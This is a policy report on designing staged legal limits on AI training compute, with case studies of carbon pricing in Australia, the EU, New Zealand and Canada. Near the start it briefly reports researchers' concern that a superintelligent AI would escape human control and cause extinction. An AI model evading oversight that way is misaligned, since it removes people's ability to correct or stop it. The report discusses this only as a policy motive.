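# Staged, legally binding limits on the computing power used to train frontier AI: design options and obstacles to ratification

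## Training compute, binding rules and regulation in stages

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The most capable models have so far tended to use the most compute, so some researchers and legislators want governments to limit it by law. A limit could apply in one country or, through a treaty, in many. A government could also introduce it in stages, with light duties first and stricter ones later. The rules would fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train models at or near the largest scale at the time.

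People want rules on training compute for different reasons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fear that an AI much smarter than humans at every mental task would escape control and cause human extinction. They propose to halt progress towards it, for decades if necessary. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also worry about large-scale harm, including automated hacking, but they would use training compute mainly to identify models that deserve a closer look. Much of the argument over binding limits is about whether the law should stop very large training runs or inspect them.

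### What training compute measures

A model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer passes data through the model and adjusts the parameters little by little to improve its output. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two numbers with decimal places is one FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

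Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; chip speed would then be the speedometer reading. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand A100s a year, and longer in practice, since chips in a large cluster seldom reach full speed. Newer chips shorten the time, but a run of this size still needs a data centre.

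Regulators like training compute as a measure partly because it can be estimated before training starts. The developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of data in advance, and anyone can use those two figures to work out roughly how much arithmetic the run will take. Tests of what a model can do are only possible once the model exists, when the developer has already spent the money and a thief could copy the model. Developers also have a financial reason to estimate compute accurately, since Heim and Koessler calculate that the hardware time for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, excluding staff and trial runs. Most universities and small firms can't afford runs that large, so a rule with a high enough threshold would not apply to them.

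The other attraction is that compute depends on physical objects. Very large runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts chips, which a supplier can refuse to sell, with data, algorithms and finished models, which are much harder to keep from people. The chips also come from a narrow supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, that TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, which leaves records for an outsider to check.

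### Thresholds, ceilings, caps and prices

A legislator could attach four quite different rules to the same count. Public debate tends to run them together under the word "threshold".

A **compute threshold** is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, though crossing it is not in itself forbidden. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000, but the customer may still move the money. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, once training a general-purpose model has used more than 10^25 FLOP, its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure, but may still train larger models. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, cited the bank rule as a warning, because many people split large payments into smaller ones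 to stay under the limit. They expected AI developers to find equally inventive ways to account for their compute if the duties became heavy.

A **per-run ceiling** limits the computing power used in any single training run, but not the number of runs below the limit. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models took more than this to train; they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24. Other proposals set much higher ceilings. Across the four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the point at which training becomes illegal ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

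Heim and Koessler would object to most ceilings on principle, because they consider compute too crude a sign of danger to determine, on its own, which safety measures a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. Scher and colleagues agree that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, but they argue that a ceiling should therefore err on the low side, since one set too high could end in catastrophe. The two sides disagree about which mistake would be worse, and better measurement of compute would not resolve that.

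An **aggregate cap** limits the total compute that all regulated developers may use in a period. Fishing quotas work the same way. An authority sets the season's tonnage of cod, divides it among the boats and, in some fisheries, lets the owners sell their shares. A **permit** is the right to use one unit under the cap. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap with tradable permits for high-stakes training runs, and a discount for developers whose safeguards do well in independent evaluations.

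A **fixed price** is a charge per unit set by law, with no limit on how many units anyone may use. In many countries, for example, shoppers must pay a charge for each plastic bag but may take as many as they like. A levy of a set dollar amount per 10^24 FLOP would likewise let developers use as much computing power as they were willing to pay for.

To illustrate the differences, suppose three developers each plan four training runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, for a total of 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

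- Under a threshold of 10^25, the regulator receives twelve sets of reports and every run goes ahead.
- Under a per-run ceiling of 10^26, every run is legal and the total does not change.
- Under an aggregate cap of 3 × 10^26, half the planned compute has to go. But one developer could buy up all the permits and spend them on a single run three times as large as the ceiling would have allowed.
- Under a fixed price, the total depends on what the runs are worth to the developers, which the regulator will not know beforehand.

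A government that fears one enormous model needs a ceiling on the size of each training run, either alone or combined with a cap on total compute, because a cap alone does not limit the largest run. If the government is concerned about the pace of the whole industry, a ceiling alone is not enough, because it does not limit the total.

### What makes a rule binding

A rule is legally binding when those it covers have a legal obligation to obey it and cannot drop that obligation at will. Within a country, a regulator or court can normally order compliance and punish a breach.

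A company pledge lacks that force, because the company that wrote it can rewrite it. Bernie Sanders's Senate office has collected several such pledges. OpenAI said that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would pause scaling or delay new models, if the technology advanced faster than the safeguards. Sanders, who wants a statutory ban on superintelligence, complains that no company has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions that pledges might still carry some weight in an American court, since a public safety commitment could create a duty of care towards people whom the company later harms, and a false one could count as misleading advertising.

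Signing a text does not make it binding either. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The government can still put pressure on the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Governments also make non-binding promises to one another in political declarations. For example, the code of conduct for advanced AI that G7 leaders agreed in October 2023 offers developers voluntary guidance, and governments have no legal duty to follow it.

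Binding rules on compute could take the form of a domestic statute or a treaty. A statute binds companies and individuals within the legislature's jurisdiction. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, meaning they formally consent to it, and each state then usually needs its own law to bind the companies on its territory. Legislatures can repeal statutes, and most treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice. Rules that rest on one official's signature can be undone even more quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for reports to the government, and President Trump revoked it upon taking office.

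As of early December 2026, laws such as the EU AI Act impose duties above certain compute thresholds, but no limit on training compute, either per run or in aggregate, appears to be in force anywhere. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation in April. None of the three frontier AI bills in the United States Congress that Hashim and colleagues take seriously has become law yet.

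### Stages and triggers

A **stage** is a period in which one set of binding duties applies, before a stricter set or a different instrument replaces it. A **trigger** is the date, event or finding that ends one stage and begins the next. A government can move to the next stage by changing the instrument, for instance from a reporting threshold to a per-run ceiling, or by tightening the existing one, for instance by lowering a ceiling from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25.

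The draft SAFE AI Act, an American bill, has a simple staged design based on dates. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. These include a power to make companies stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", wording that on its face is broad enough to cover compute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, starts with its most severe stage and ties the end of that stage to an event instead of a date. Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

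Scher and colleagues sketch a slower path to an agreement between the United States and China, which they call hypothetical. It begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and confidential exchanges about each side's systems. In the third step, the two governments negotiate a ban on training runs above the ceiling and test ways of checking compliance. The earlier steps build trust, but nothing is legally binding until the formal agreement takes effect in the fourth step.

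The case for a light first stage is largely that regulators need time to build competence. Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that a register of large models was ready to become law, but that licences and compulsory safety tests were not, because nobody had settled how to test. The office running the register would meanwhile gain the staff and knowledge for harder tasks. The counterargument is that the technology is moving quickly. Hashim, who welcomes the SAFE draft, calls its 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem.

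### Why carbon pricing is the usual comparison

Carbon pricing makes companies pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, through a tax or a limited number of permits. Like compute regulation, it gives the regulator something physical to count. Power companies can measure emissions at the chimney, and data centres log their chip-hours. Both policies also face strong opposition. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the AI industry, which he regards as vital to global competition and the stock market. Opponents of carbon pricing have given similar warnings about jobs and competitiveness.

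Carbon pricing also has a long record. The European Union opened its emissions market in 2005 with too many permits, and the price crashed; regulators later tightened the cap. Christoph puts the fall in the emissions it covers at roughly 47 per cent, though subsidies for renewable power and other policies contributed. Compute regulation has no comparable history, so it makes sense to study that of another field.

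The comparison is weakest on harm. As Christoph concedes, "Compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but a training run does no harm merely by being large. More compute tends to lower a model's error rate, which tends to bring new abilities, some of which can be dangerous, but each of these relationships is loose. Small models can be dangerous too, and a cap on frontier training would not cover them. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design model, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents.

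The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time as methods improve, a trend known as **algorithmic progress**. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held, a fixed ceiling would after three years allow models as capable as those that needed sixteen times as much compute at the start. A carbon cap does not weaken in this way, so carbon pricing is a better guide to how governments introduce, tighten and lose a limit than to where a compute limit should be set.

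## From a fixed price to a traded price: Australia's carbon scheme and its repeal

In 2011 Australia passed a law to price carbon in two stages. Large emitters would pay a fixed price for each tonne of greenhouse gas from July 2012, then buy permits at auction under a cap on total emissions from July 2015. Parliament repealed the law in July 2014, a year before the second stage was due. New Zealand introduced a fixed-price option at about the same time as Australia's law, and its scheme lasted long enough to reach auctions.

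### From a failed trading bill to a fixed price

In 2007 both sides of Australian politics wanted emissions trading. John Howard, the conservative prime minister, promised a scheme if he won that year's election. Labor, the centre-left party that defeated him, then drafted one. Its 2009 bill would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits, after one year at a fixed price of A$10 a tonne.

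Labor had no majority in the Senate, the upper house, which rejected the bill in August 2009 by 42 votes to 30. The opposition leader, Malcolm Turnbull, had reportedly agreed to support an amended version, according to the Parliamentary Library chronology *Australian climate change policy to 2015* (Talberg, Hui and Loynes, 2016). On 1 December his party replaced him with Tony Abbott, and the deal collapsed. The Senate rejected the bill again the next day, by 41 to 33. Only two senators from Abbott's Liberal Party voted for it (Sustainability Matters, *ETS defeated*, 2009).

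The Greens, who considered the scheme too weak, also voted against it, and their five seats could have changed the result. Ten years later, a Labor politician still blamed them for Australia's lack of an effective climate policy. An article in Lifehacker Australia rejects this, on the grounds that one vote in 2009 did not cause the later disputes.

Labor's prime minister, Kevin Rudd, postponed the scheme in April 2010 and lost his job to Julia Gillard in June. During the election campaign that followed, Gillard promised, "There will be no carbon tax under the Government I lead." She failed to win a majority and needed the Greens and three independents to stay in office. As part of her agreement with the Greens, she set up a committee on carbon pricing, open only to members of parliament who accepted that Australia needed a carbon price. The Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National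 parties, refused to take part. The committee's plan became the Clean Energy Act, which passed in November 2011 without the Coalition's support.

### Why the fixed price came first

A cap requires a limit on total emissions, and Gillard's partners could not agree on one. Labor had committed to cutting emissions by only 5 per cent below 2000 levels by 2020, or by more if other countries did enough. The Greens wanted much deeper cuts. A fixed price allowed both to vote for a law and leave the cap for later. They also created an independent Climate Change Authority to advise on the level of the cap, among other things.

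Some businesses had their own reasons to want a fixed price. *Bills Digest no. 16 2013–14* (Talberg, Swoboda and colleagues, 2013), a briefing for members of parliament on the repeal bills, explains that the fixed price was meant to give investors certainty in the early years. The Business Council of Australia had asked for a slow start with a low initial price. Other groups, including the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, opposed the scheme while there was no binding international agreement.

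Australia's *Clean Energy Act 2011* required a company responsible for a large emitting site to give the Clean Energy Regulator one unit for each tonne emitted, or pay a charge for the shortfall. For the first three years, the government would sell companies as many units as they needed at a fixed price. The price was A$23 in 2012–13 and A$24.15 in 2013–14, and would have been A$25.40 in 2014–15. *Carbon Price Update* (2013), a briefing by the lobbying firm Hawker Britton, describes the rises as 2.5 per cent a year above inflation.

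In its first stage, the scheme worked much more like a tax than a permit market, even though companies bought "units". They could not resell the units they bought at the fixed price or save them for later years. They could transfer only the units that the government gave away free.

### The safeguards for the change

The drafters expected trouble over the cap, so they included a default. According to C2ES's *Australia Pricing Mechanism* (2011), a think tank's summary, a cap consistent with the 5 per cent target would apply if Parliament could not agree on the first caps by May 2014. Deadlock would therefore not have stopped trading from starting.

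They also limited how far the market price could move in its first three years. The ceiling would start A$20 above the expected international price and rise by 5 per cent a year in real terms. If the market price reached the ceiling, companies could buy additional units from the government at that price. There would also be a minimum price. Australian companies would be able to use foreign permits, which might be very cheap, so the government planned a charge on those permits to keep them from undercutting the minimum.

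In August 2012, two months after the scheme started, the government gave up the minimum price in order to link with the European Union's carbon market. Australian companies would be able to buy European permits from 2015, and trade in both directions would follow by mid-2018. Parliament repealed the charge on foreign permits later that year in the *Clean Energy Amendment (International Emissions Trading and Other Measures) Act 2012*. The link gave Australia access to a much larger market, but the Australian price would then follow the European one, which in 2013 was far below A$23. Emitters could therefore expect the second stage to cost them less than the first.

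The government also took steps to soften the cost. About half of the expected revenue went to low- and middle-income households through tax cuts and higher benefits. Exporters with high emissions, such as aluminium smelters, received free units, as did the dirtiest coal-fired power stations. This assistance preserved the incentive to cut emissions. A household received the same payment however much power it used. The free units depended on past or industry-average emissions, so a company that polluted less still saved money.

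### What two years of carbon pricing achieved

The scheme covered 348 companies and other organisations in its first year, responsible for over 60 per cent of national emissions. The most detailed estimate of its effect comes from a university working paper, *Impact of the carbon price on Australia's electricity demand, supply and emissions* (O'Gorman and Jotzo, 2014). It covers the main electricity market, which accounts for about 80 per cent of the country's generation. Emissions from that market were 8.2 per cent lower in the two years after July 2012 than in the two years before.

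Some of that fall would have happened anyway. Demand for power had been declining since 2010, and a separate law required electricity retailers to buy more renewable energy. O'Gorman and Jotzo therefore estimated the effect of the carbon price on demand and on supply separately.

On the demand side, they multiplied the rise in electricity prices caused by the carbon price by published estimates of price elasticity, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. The carbon price raised power prices for large industrial users by about 14.5 per cent. Their demand would fall by about 1.5 per cent with an elasticity of −0.10, meaning that a 10 per cent price rise reduces demand by 1 per cent, and by 3.5 per cent with an elasticity of −0.24. The same method gave a fall of 1.3 to 1.9 per cent for households and smaller businesses, where the upper figure also allows for publicity having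 made people more careful with electricity.

On the supply side, the carbon price made coal power more expensive relative to gas and renewables. O'Gorman and Jotzo began with the total fall in emissions per unit of electricity and subtracted every other cause they could identify. For the change from 2011–12 to 2012–13, they calculated:

| Change in emissions intensity | kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour |
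|---|---|
| Total fall | 42 |
| Renewable energy law | −8 |
| Hydropower companies saving water for after July 2012 | −4 |
| Better fuel and more efficient plants | −3 |
| Other changes in the mix of fossil fuels | −2 |
| Flood at the Yallourn coal power station | −1 |
| Remainder, attributed to the carbon price | 24 |

With this method, any cause they missed would end up in the remainder, so they treated 24 kg as the upper bound and took two-thirds of it, 16 kg, as the lower bound. Combining the effects on demand and supply, they estimated that the carbon price cut emissions in this market by 11 to 17 million tonnes over two years, or by 3.2 to 5 per cent in the first year and 3.5 to 5.6 per cent in the second.

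This effect is real but modest, probably in part because of the threat of repeal. When the scheme began, 40 per cent of the experts in one survey, some of them from companies that had to pay, expected repeal by 2016. A power station has to earn money for decades, so few investors would build one in response to a price that might disappear in two years. Most coal plants that reduced capacity did so temporarily. Hydropower companies, however, had a reason to sell as much as possible while prices were high. RenewEconomy's *One year on from the carbon price, Australia's emissions rebound is clear* reports that emissions rose again after repeal. This is consistent with the carbon price having worked, although emissions may have risen partly because hydropower companies had used up their stored water.

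### How the scheme ended

In July 2013 Rudd, who had just replaced Gillard as prime minister, announced that carbon trading would start in July 2014, a year early, citing the cost of living. Labor estimated that an average household would save A$380 in the first year, largely because the European price was so low. His climate minister presented the plan as a way to "terminate the carbon tax". The Greens opposed it, partly because Labor would have cut other climate programmes to make up for the lost revenue.

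Labor lost the September 2013 election before it could change the law. Abbott had called the vote a referendum on the carbon tax and promised to make repeal his first item of business. The lower house passed the repeal bills in November, but the Senate still had its old membership and rejected the last of them in March 2014. The senators elected in 2013 took their seats in July. They voted down most of the package on 10 July and passed it a week later. Repeal took effect retroactively from 1 July 2014, the date Labor had planned for trading to begin.

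After the repeal, Australia had no tradable national credits for industrial emitters until Parliament reformed the later Safeguard Mechanism in 2023, according to ICAP, an intergovernmental forum on emissions trading.

### New Zealand and the competing explanations

New Zealand's Labour government passed an emissions trading law in September 2008 and lost an election two months later. The conservative National Party, which had promised to amend the scheme, kept it but made it much cheaper for companies. From July 2010, energy and industrial companies had to surrender only one unit for every two tonnes they emitted. They could also pay the government NZ$25 in place of a unit, so they paid at most NZ$12.50 a tonne. Unlike in Australia, companies could trade units from the start, and the fixed price served as a ceiling on the market. Many paid much less because they could use cheap foreign credits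 until 2015.

In 2020 New Zealand legislated to limit the supply of units, and it held its first auction in March 2021. It replaced the fixed-price option with a reserve of extra units, which the government would sell if the auction price reached a set level. Companies could cover any amount of emissions under the fixed-price option, but the reserve could run out, so the second stage put a firmer limit on emissions.

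Several explanations of Australia's repeal are plausible, and New Zealand helps with some more than others.

The three-year fixed price led people to call the scheme a carbon tax, although Talberg and colleagues' digest describes the whole design as emissions trading. The name even appears in the title of the repeal law, the *Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Act 2014*. New Zealand's experience gives some support to the idea that the name hurt the scheme. Its government planned a carbon tax for 2007 but abandoned it in 2005 for lack of votes in parliament, while its later trading scheme survived. But the name can't explain everything, since Australia's Senate had twice rejected a bill that was openly for emissions trading.

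The Coalition accused Gillard of breaking her promise not to introduce a carbon tax. Whether she did depends on whether a fixed price with trading to follow counts as a carbon tax, and the digest treats the two terms as distinct. That distinction was hard to explain to voters whose government was charging A$23 a tonne by law. In New Zealand, National did roughly what it had promised, and its scheme drew no comparable accusation. This is consistent with the perceived broken promise having mattered in Australia, but it doesn't show how much, and Abbott had already opposed the 2009 scheme before Gillard made the promise.

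**Power bills.** O'Gorman and Jotzo estimate that the carbon price raised household electricity prices by 10 per cent over two years, while other costs added 15 per cent. Prices had already risen by 54 per cent in the four years before. In 2012–13 the carbon price made up 9 per cent of the average bill, while poles, wires and other network costs made up 51 per cent. The Australian Treasury's *Australia with carbon pricing* predicted that the carbon price would raise overall consumer prices by only 0.7 per cent. But households knew a year in advance when it would start, and the Coalition kept reminding them of it, so they could blame it for a much larger increase than it caused.

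New Zealand fits this explanation well. Its carbon price was at most about half of Australia's, and it generates most of its electricity from renewable sources, chiefly hydropower, while Australia got about 75 per cent from coal. As a result, the effect on bills was much smaller. The price was also too low for many years to change emissions much, so the scheme may have survived partly because it required so little of emitters.

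**Party competition.** Kellow (2017) attributes Australian climate policy's troubles partly to the nature of the issue and partly to politicians' use of it for advantage. Abbott became leader because his party rejected a deal on emissions trading, and he then made opposition to carbon pricing central to his campaign. In New Zealand, each major party inherited the scheme from the other and kept it, though National weakened it and Labour later tightened it. This is the clearest political difference between the two countries, but it doesn't explain why Australia's parties, which had agreed in 2007, stopped agreeing two years later. High power prices and reliance on coal may have made opposition more rewarding in Australia, in which case this explanation isn't separate from the previous one.

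Australia's trading stage had been legislated but had not begun when people voted in 2013. An election before the second stage is not enough to end a scheme, though. New Zealand's survived four general elections between the start of its fixed-price option in 2010 and its first auction in 2021.

The form of the first stage may have mattered more. New Zealand companies and forest owners already held tradable units, which would have lost value on repeal. Most Australian companies had only bought units to hand back to the regulator, so few had anything to lose. If trading had started in Australia, some companies would have bought permits for future years and might have lobbied to protect them. This is a guess, but it would explain why New Zealand could leave its second stage until much later.

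Party competition and the cost to households seem to explain more of the difference between the two countries than the timing of the second stage does. The label and the broken promise probably made the campaign against the scheme more effective. The timing then made the scheme easier to attack, because voters had experienced only the stage with the higher price.

### An election between two stages

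Australia's lower house sits for at most about three years, so a three-year first stage was almost certain to include an election. The drafters had included safeguards against deadlock over the cap and sudden changes in the market price, but these could not stop a new majority from repealing the law. The old Senate delayed repeal for several months, until its members' terms ended.

With a shorter first stage, voters would have been judging a traded price instead of a fixed one. The 2009 bill fixed the price for only one year. If the 2011 law had done the same, trading would have begun in July 2013, about two months before the election, and companies might already have been paying less if a European link had been in place. It is doubtful that this would have saved the scheme, because Abbott wanted to repeal all of it and permit holders would have had only about two months to organise.

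Labor's 2009 bill would have gone almost straight to trading, but it failed to pass, so the repeal doesn't show that Labor should have skipped the fixed price. The fixed price let Labor and the Greens agree on a law while they still disagreed about the cap, but it may also have made the scheme easier to repeal. One repeal can't show how often this happens. Australia had the high price, the broken promise and the unfinished second stage all at once, and New Zealand differed in too many ways for a comparison to separate their effects.

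A staged limit on training compute would not appear on household power bills the way the carbon price did, which removes one of the more likely causes of Australia's repeal. Timing would still be a problem. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so it would have to pass into law by early May 2027 for them to start before the American presidential election of November 2028.

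## Tightening a weak first stage: Europe, Australia's second attempt and Canada

Australia's 2011 law would have moved to a stricter stage by replacing a fixed price with a cap. The other way is to tighten the existing instrument by lowering the limit, covering more emitters or enforcing the rules better. Policy researchers call this ratcheting up, and some also claim that a weak rule can make a strong one possible later. They often cite the European Union's carbon market, because emissions from the power stations and factories it covers have halved despite its loose start. Australia and Canada are a harder test of that claim, because each has tightened one carbon policy and abandoned another.

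### Europe's trial phase

The EU chose a carbon market partly because a carbon tax would have needed the consent of every member state. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, call this a decisive factor.

The EU Emissions Trading System opened in 2005 with a three-year trial phase for power stations and large factories. National governments decided how many permits to issue, subject to review by the European Commission, and EU law required governments to give almost all the permits away. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) traces the system's reforms up to 2018 through documents and interviews with 19 officials and researchers. It describes a race to the bottom, in which every government had a reason to be generous to its own companies.

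Governments had little data on the emissions of individual firms, so they did not know how generous they had been with permits. In late April 2006 several countries reported that their 2005 emissions had been well below expectations. The price of a permit fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). It recovered a little, then began a long decline. By 2007 a permit cost less than 20 cents, as Ifri, a French research institute, noted at the time. Companies generally could not save trial permits for the next phase, so once everyone had enough, surplus permits were worth almost nothing.

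A price near zero gave companies almost no reason to cut emissions. But the Commission now had a year of checked figures, which one of its officials, Peter Zapfel, called "a much better fact-based platform". Leipprand and colleagues argue that the low price also helped the reformers, because it contradicted the warnings about ruinous costs and showed that the system needed repair.

### How the EU tightened the cap

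A 2009 law replaced the national caps with a single EU-wide cap from 2013. Governments accepted this transfer of power to Brussels, which they rarely welcome, because they were tired of haggling with their own industries. "No-one wanted to continue with national allocation", one interviewee recalled. Most power companies now had to buy their permits at auction. Other industries, which face more foreign competition, kept many free permits, and the EU calculated their shares from common benchmarks instead of letting each government set them.

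The 2009 law also made the cap fall every year without a further vote. The yearly cut is a percentage of a fixed base, the average number of permits in 2008–2012, so the cap falls in a straight line. DEHSt's *Increasing Climate Protection Ambition*, a page by Germany's emissions trading authority, puts the present cut of 4.3 per cent at 84 million permits a year. Later laws raised the rate twice. ICAP gives the current rates and those that the Commission proposed in July 2026:

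| Years | Yearly cut in the cap |
|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% |
| From 2028, under current law | 4.4% |
| 2031–2035, as proposed | 3.7% |
| 2036–2040, as proposed | 1.7% |

A falling cap has little effect while companies hold a large stock of spare permits. In the EU, the surplus grew to about two billion permits after the 2008 recession reduced emissions and companies used cheap foreign credits. The EU first postponed the auction of 900 million permits, then set up the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. When more than 833 million permits are in circulation, the EU withholds a share of that number from coming auctions and places it in the reserve. When fewer than 400 million are, it returns some to the market. A 2018 law doubled the share from 12 to 24 per cent until 2023, so a surplus of two billion would shrink by 480 million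 in a year. It also cancelled permits in the reserve above a certain number, and 3.2 billion had been cancelled by the end of 2024, according to a Commission announcement carried by Emirates7.

The reserve nearly failed to pass. Several central and eastern European countries that relied on coal had enough votes to block it, and gave way only when the others agreed to let them contribute fewer permits to it. By the summer of 2018 the permit price had risen to between €20 and €30. In 2023 the EU raised the system's 2030 target from a 43 per cent cut below 2005 levels to a 62 per cent cut. The reform also removed 90 million permits from the cap in 2024 and 27 million in 2026, according to Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2023).

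### Results and the 2026 proposals

The European Commission (2025) reports that the system "has helped" halve emissions from power, heat and industry since 2005. Other policies and the recession also contributed. Auctions have raised about €248 billion, most of it for national budgets. Emissions fell by 5 per cent in 2024, as Agence Europe's *ETS* reported, but by only 1.3 per cent in 2025, according to Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). Heavy industry's emissions fell by 2.5 per cent in 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* (2026) attributes part of this fall to weaker construction and other economic activity.

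In March 2026 EU leaders asked for a review that would make the carbon price less volatile and soften its effect on electricity prices. In April the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits in the reserve, and on 17 July it proposed the slower cuts shown in the table. If the base stayed the same, the cap would fall by about 72 million permits a year in the early 2030s and 33 million a year after that, compared with 86 million under current law. New permits would continue into the 2040s instead of ending around 2039. Companies could also keep free permits for longer if they had plans for climate investment.

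WWF and other analysts estimate that the changes would add about two billion tonnes of emissions, according to Dwyer's *Q&A* for Carbon Brief (2026). The European Commission replies that the changes would give industry "breathing space" and still meet the EU's 2040 target of a 90 per cent net cut. EEB's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* argues that the plan penalises companies that have already invested in clean production. Öko-Institut's *Out of balance* warns that a higher cap could weaken the carbon price, though it welcomes the plan to cover waste incineration and more shipping.

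These are proposals, and the EU institutions aim to reach agreement in early 2027. The cap would still fall every year, though more slowly, so the changes are far from a repeal. But they show that the stricter limits a law schedules for later years can be weakened before they take effect.

The EU has already delayed a second carbon market, for heating and road fuel. A 2023 law created it, with trading due to begin in 2027. ICAP reports that an amendment, now enacted, moves the start to January 2028 to give governments more time to prepare. Fuel suppliers would buy the permits and pass on the cost to drivers and households. Euronews (2025) notes that the two markets together would cover about 75 per cent of EU emissions, up from 40 per cent. The duty to monitor and report emissions still began in 2025, so the regulator will have data before anyone needs a permit, which was not the case in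 the first market.

### Australia's Safeguard Mechanism

The Coalition government that repealed Australia's carbon price in 2014 replaced it with a much weaker policy, the Safeguard Mechanism, which took effect in July 2016. It applies to industrial sites that emit more than 100,000 tonnes a year, such as coal mines, gas plants and steelworks, and gives each a limit called a baseline. The first baselines were close to or above each site's highest past emissions, and companies could apply for higher ones, so few had to change anything.

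Labor returned to office in 2022 and kept the mechanism. Its 2023 reform, which passed with the Greens' votes and against the Coalition's, reduces baselines by 4.9 per cent a year, or by about a third by 2030. A site that emits less than its baseline earns credits it can sell. A site that emits more must buy those credits or offsets, which are certificates for cuts made elsewhere, such as by planting trees. Baselines rise with production, so a mine that digs more coal is allowed to emit more, and the baselines alone do not cap total emissions.

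The latest results are for 2024–25, the second year of the reform. Emissions fell by 5.5 per cent over the year and by 12 per cent since 2022–23, according to RenewEconomy's *Most heavy emitters blow their carbon budgets*. But 141 of the 208 sites exceeded their baselines and turned to offsets. EcoNews' *Latest Safeguard Mechanism data* reports that emissions at the sites themselves fell by only 2.3 per cent, while the use of offsets rose from 7.6 million to 10.8 million. The 5.5 per cent figure is probably higher because it subtracts credits. If so, companies have met the stricter limits more by buying credits than by changing how they work, and the reform's value depends heavily on whether the offsets represent real cuts.

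The limits have nevertheless begun to bind. Carbon Market Institute's *Safeguard Mechanism performance promising as industry prepares for critical review* (2026) reports that 2024–25 was the first year since the reform in which the sites' total emissions exceeded their total baselines. The government's 2026–27 review will therefore come just as costs start to rise. Unlike the 2012 carbon price, the reformed mechanism has already outlasted an election, which Labor won in May 2025.

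### Canada's two carbon prices

A 2018 Canadian law set up two carbon prices. One was a charge on petrol, natural gas and other fuels, which consumers paid through higher prices. The other applied to large industrial sites, which paid only for emissions above a standard for their type of product. Provinces could run their own systems if they met federal requirements. Both prices started at C$20 a tonne in 2019 and were to rise every year.

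The fuel charge reached C$80 in April 2024, or about 18 cents on a litre of petrol. The government returned most of the money to households in regular payments, but drivers saw the charge every time they filled up. The Conservative opposition campaigned to "axe the tax" and could renew its attack each April, when the charge rose. The governing Liberals weakened their case in 2023 by exempting heating oil for three years. When Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025, one of his first acts was to cut the charge to zero from 1 April. The law allowed the cabinet to set the rate, so he did not need a vote in Parliament. The Liberals won the election later in April.

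Carney kept the industrial price, which rose to C$95 that year. The same government made both decisions under the same law, which makes this a closer comparison than any between two countries. The main differences were who paid and how easily voters could see the cost. Industrial sites also paid for only part of their emissions, which kept their average cost low. The industrial price has still had trouble, with Alberta, the main oil-producing province, freezing its own at C$95 in May 2025.

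### Why a weak rule might lead to a strong one

Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, observed that California and the EU supported clean technology before they priced carbon. They argued that this order worked politically because it built up industries with an interest in climate policy and made cutting emissions cheaper. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, developed this into a more general theory, which others have since applied to tightening a single policy.

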